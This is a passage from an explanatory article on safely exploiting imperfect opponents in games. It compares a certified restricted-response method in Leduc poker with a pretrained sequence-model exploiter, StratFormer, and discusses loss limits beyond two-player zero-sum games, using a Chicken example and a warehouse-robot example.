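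Playing safely limits gains. CS-RNR earned only 18% of what a best response to the known opponents would have earned, partly because slight deviations take a long time to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a change in an action's frequency from 10% to 28% takes around 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide between 40 and 155 observations per situation. Of the 12 opponents that deviated slightly, CS-RNR exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. It lost very slightly to two of those seven.

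In a larger version of Leduc, it also earned nothing from three opponents with blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because the situation where they blundered rarely arose. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it gained 0.181 points per game with a budget of 0.05 and never used a strategy with exploitability above 0.003.

Unlike under the gift rule, the player can use the budget without earning it first. A budget of 0.15 allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas the gift rule allows none.

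Step 5 requires the rules and payoffs of the game, an equilibrium strategy and an exact search of every possible reply. In Leduc, which has 288 distinct decision situations, the search takes about 3 milliseconds and computing the restricted response takes several seconds. Full-scale poker is too large for an exact search, and Li and Huang name approximate checks as the main task for future work. The pallet robot's lane would also need an approximate check because its positions and speeds are continuous.

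### An exploiter trained in advance

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains a sequence model before the match on 50 generated Leduc opponents, each an equilibrium strategy with shifted action probabilities. The model first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy itself, then learns to exploit them. During a match, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts by reading the history and running totals of the opponent's actions.

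In the second stage of training, the network imitated a blend of equilibrium play and the best response to the current opponent. For an opponent with exploitability ε, the weight on equilibrium play was

λ(ε) = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

so an opponent with ε = 0.2 got a weight of 0.175, and one with ε above 0.4 got none. This makes the network bolder against weaker opponents, but it doesn't limit what the network itself can lose.

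StratFormer gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play against 12 new opponents. (A big blind is a standard bet, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Li and Huang's chips.) It did better than equilibrium play against eight of the 12. It gained 0.821 against a reckless player who raised far too often, but lost 0.171 against one who called a little too often. Caen and colleagues think it lost there because it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folded. The same procedure generated the 12 opponents and the training opponents, with different random draws, so these results are little evidence of how StratFormer would do against unfamiliar kinds of play.

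Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because, against the equilibrium strategy, it did only 0.05 worse than that strategy does against itself. This test does not measure exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move with equal probability, but it loses every round to paper. A proper test would train an opponent against StratFormer or compute the best response to it, as Li and Huang do. Caen and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

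### Outside two-player zero-sum games

All the guarantees above are clearest when two players have exactly opposed interests. With more players, two opponents' actions can be harmless separately but hurt the ego agent together, and an equilibrium strategy no longer secures a fixed value. Ganzfried extends the restricted response to such games by assuming that each opponent follows the model of it with some probability and otherwise plays a best response for its own benefit. This is a sensible way to choose a strategy, but it bounds the loss only if the opponents behave that way.

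A designer can still measure losses relative to the maximin payoff. In a game of Chicken where a crash has a payoff of −10, always swerving guarantees at least −1. A driver willing to accept 0.15 less than that guarantee could go straight at most 1.7% of the time, no matter how sure they were that the other driver would swerve. The limit is valid but leaves almost no room to benefit from a cooperative opponent.

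Like low regret, a limit on expected losses doesn't prevent collisions. If the pallet robot loses 20 points in a collision and nothing else goes wrong, a limit of 0.15 points per crossing allows one collision in about 133 crossings. The gift rule can be worse, because in the lane it would let a robot that had gained 20 points from others' mistakes lose them all in a single crossing where a collision was certain.

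The designer could pass the strategy's actions through a safety filter, so that the budget governs only the choices the filter permits, but the check would then have to cover the strategy and the filter together. Li and Huang's guarantee requires the player to carry out the certified strategy unchanged, and a filter changes some of its actions.
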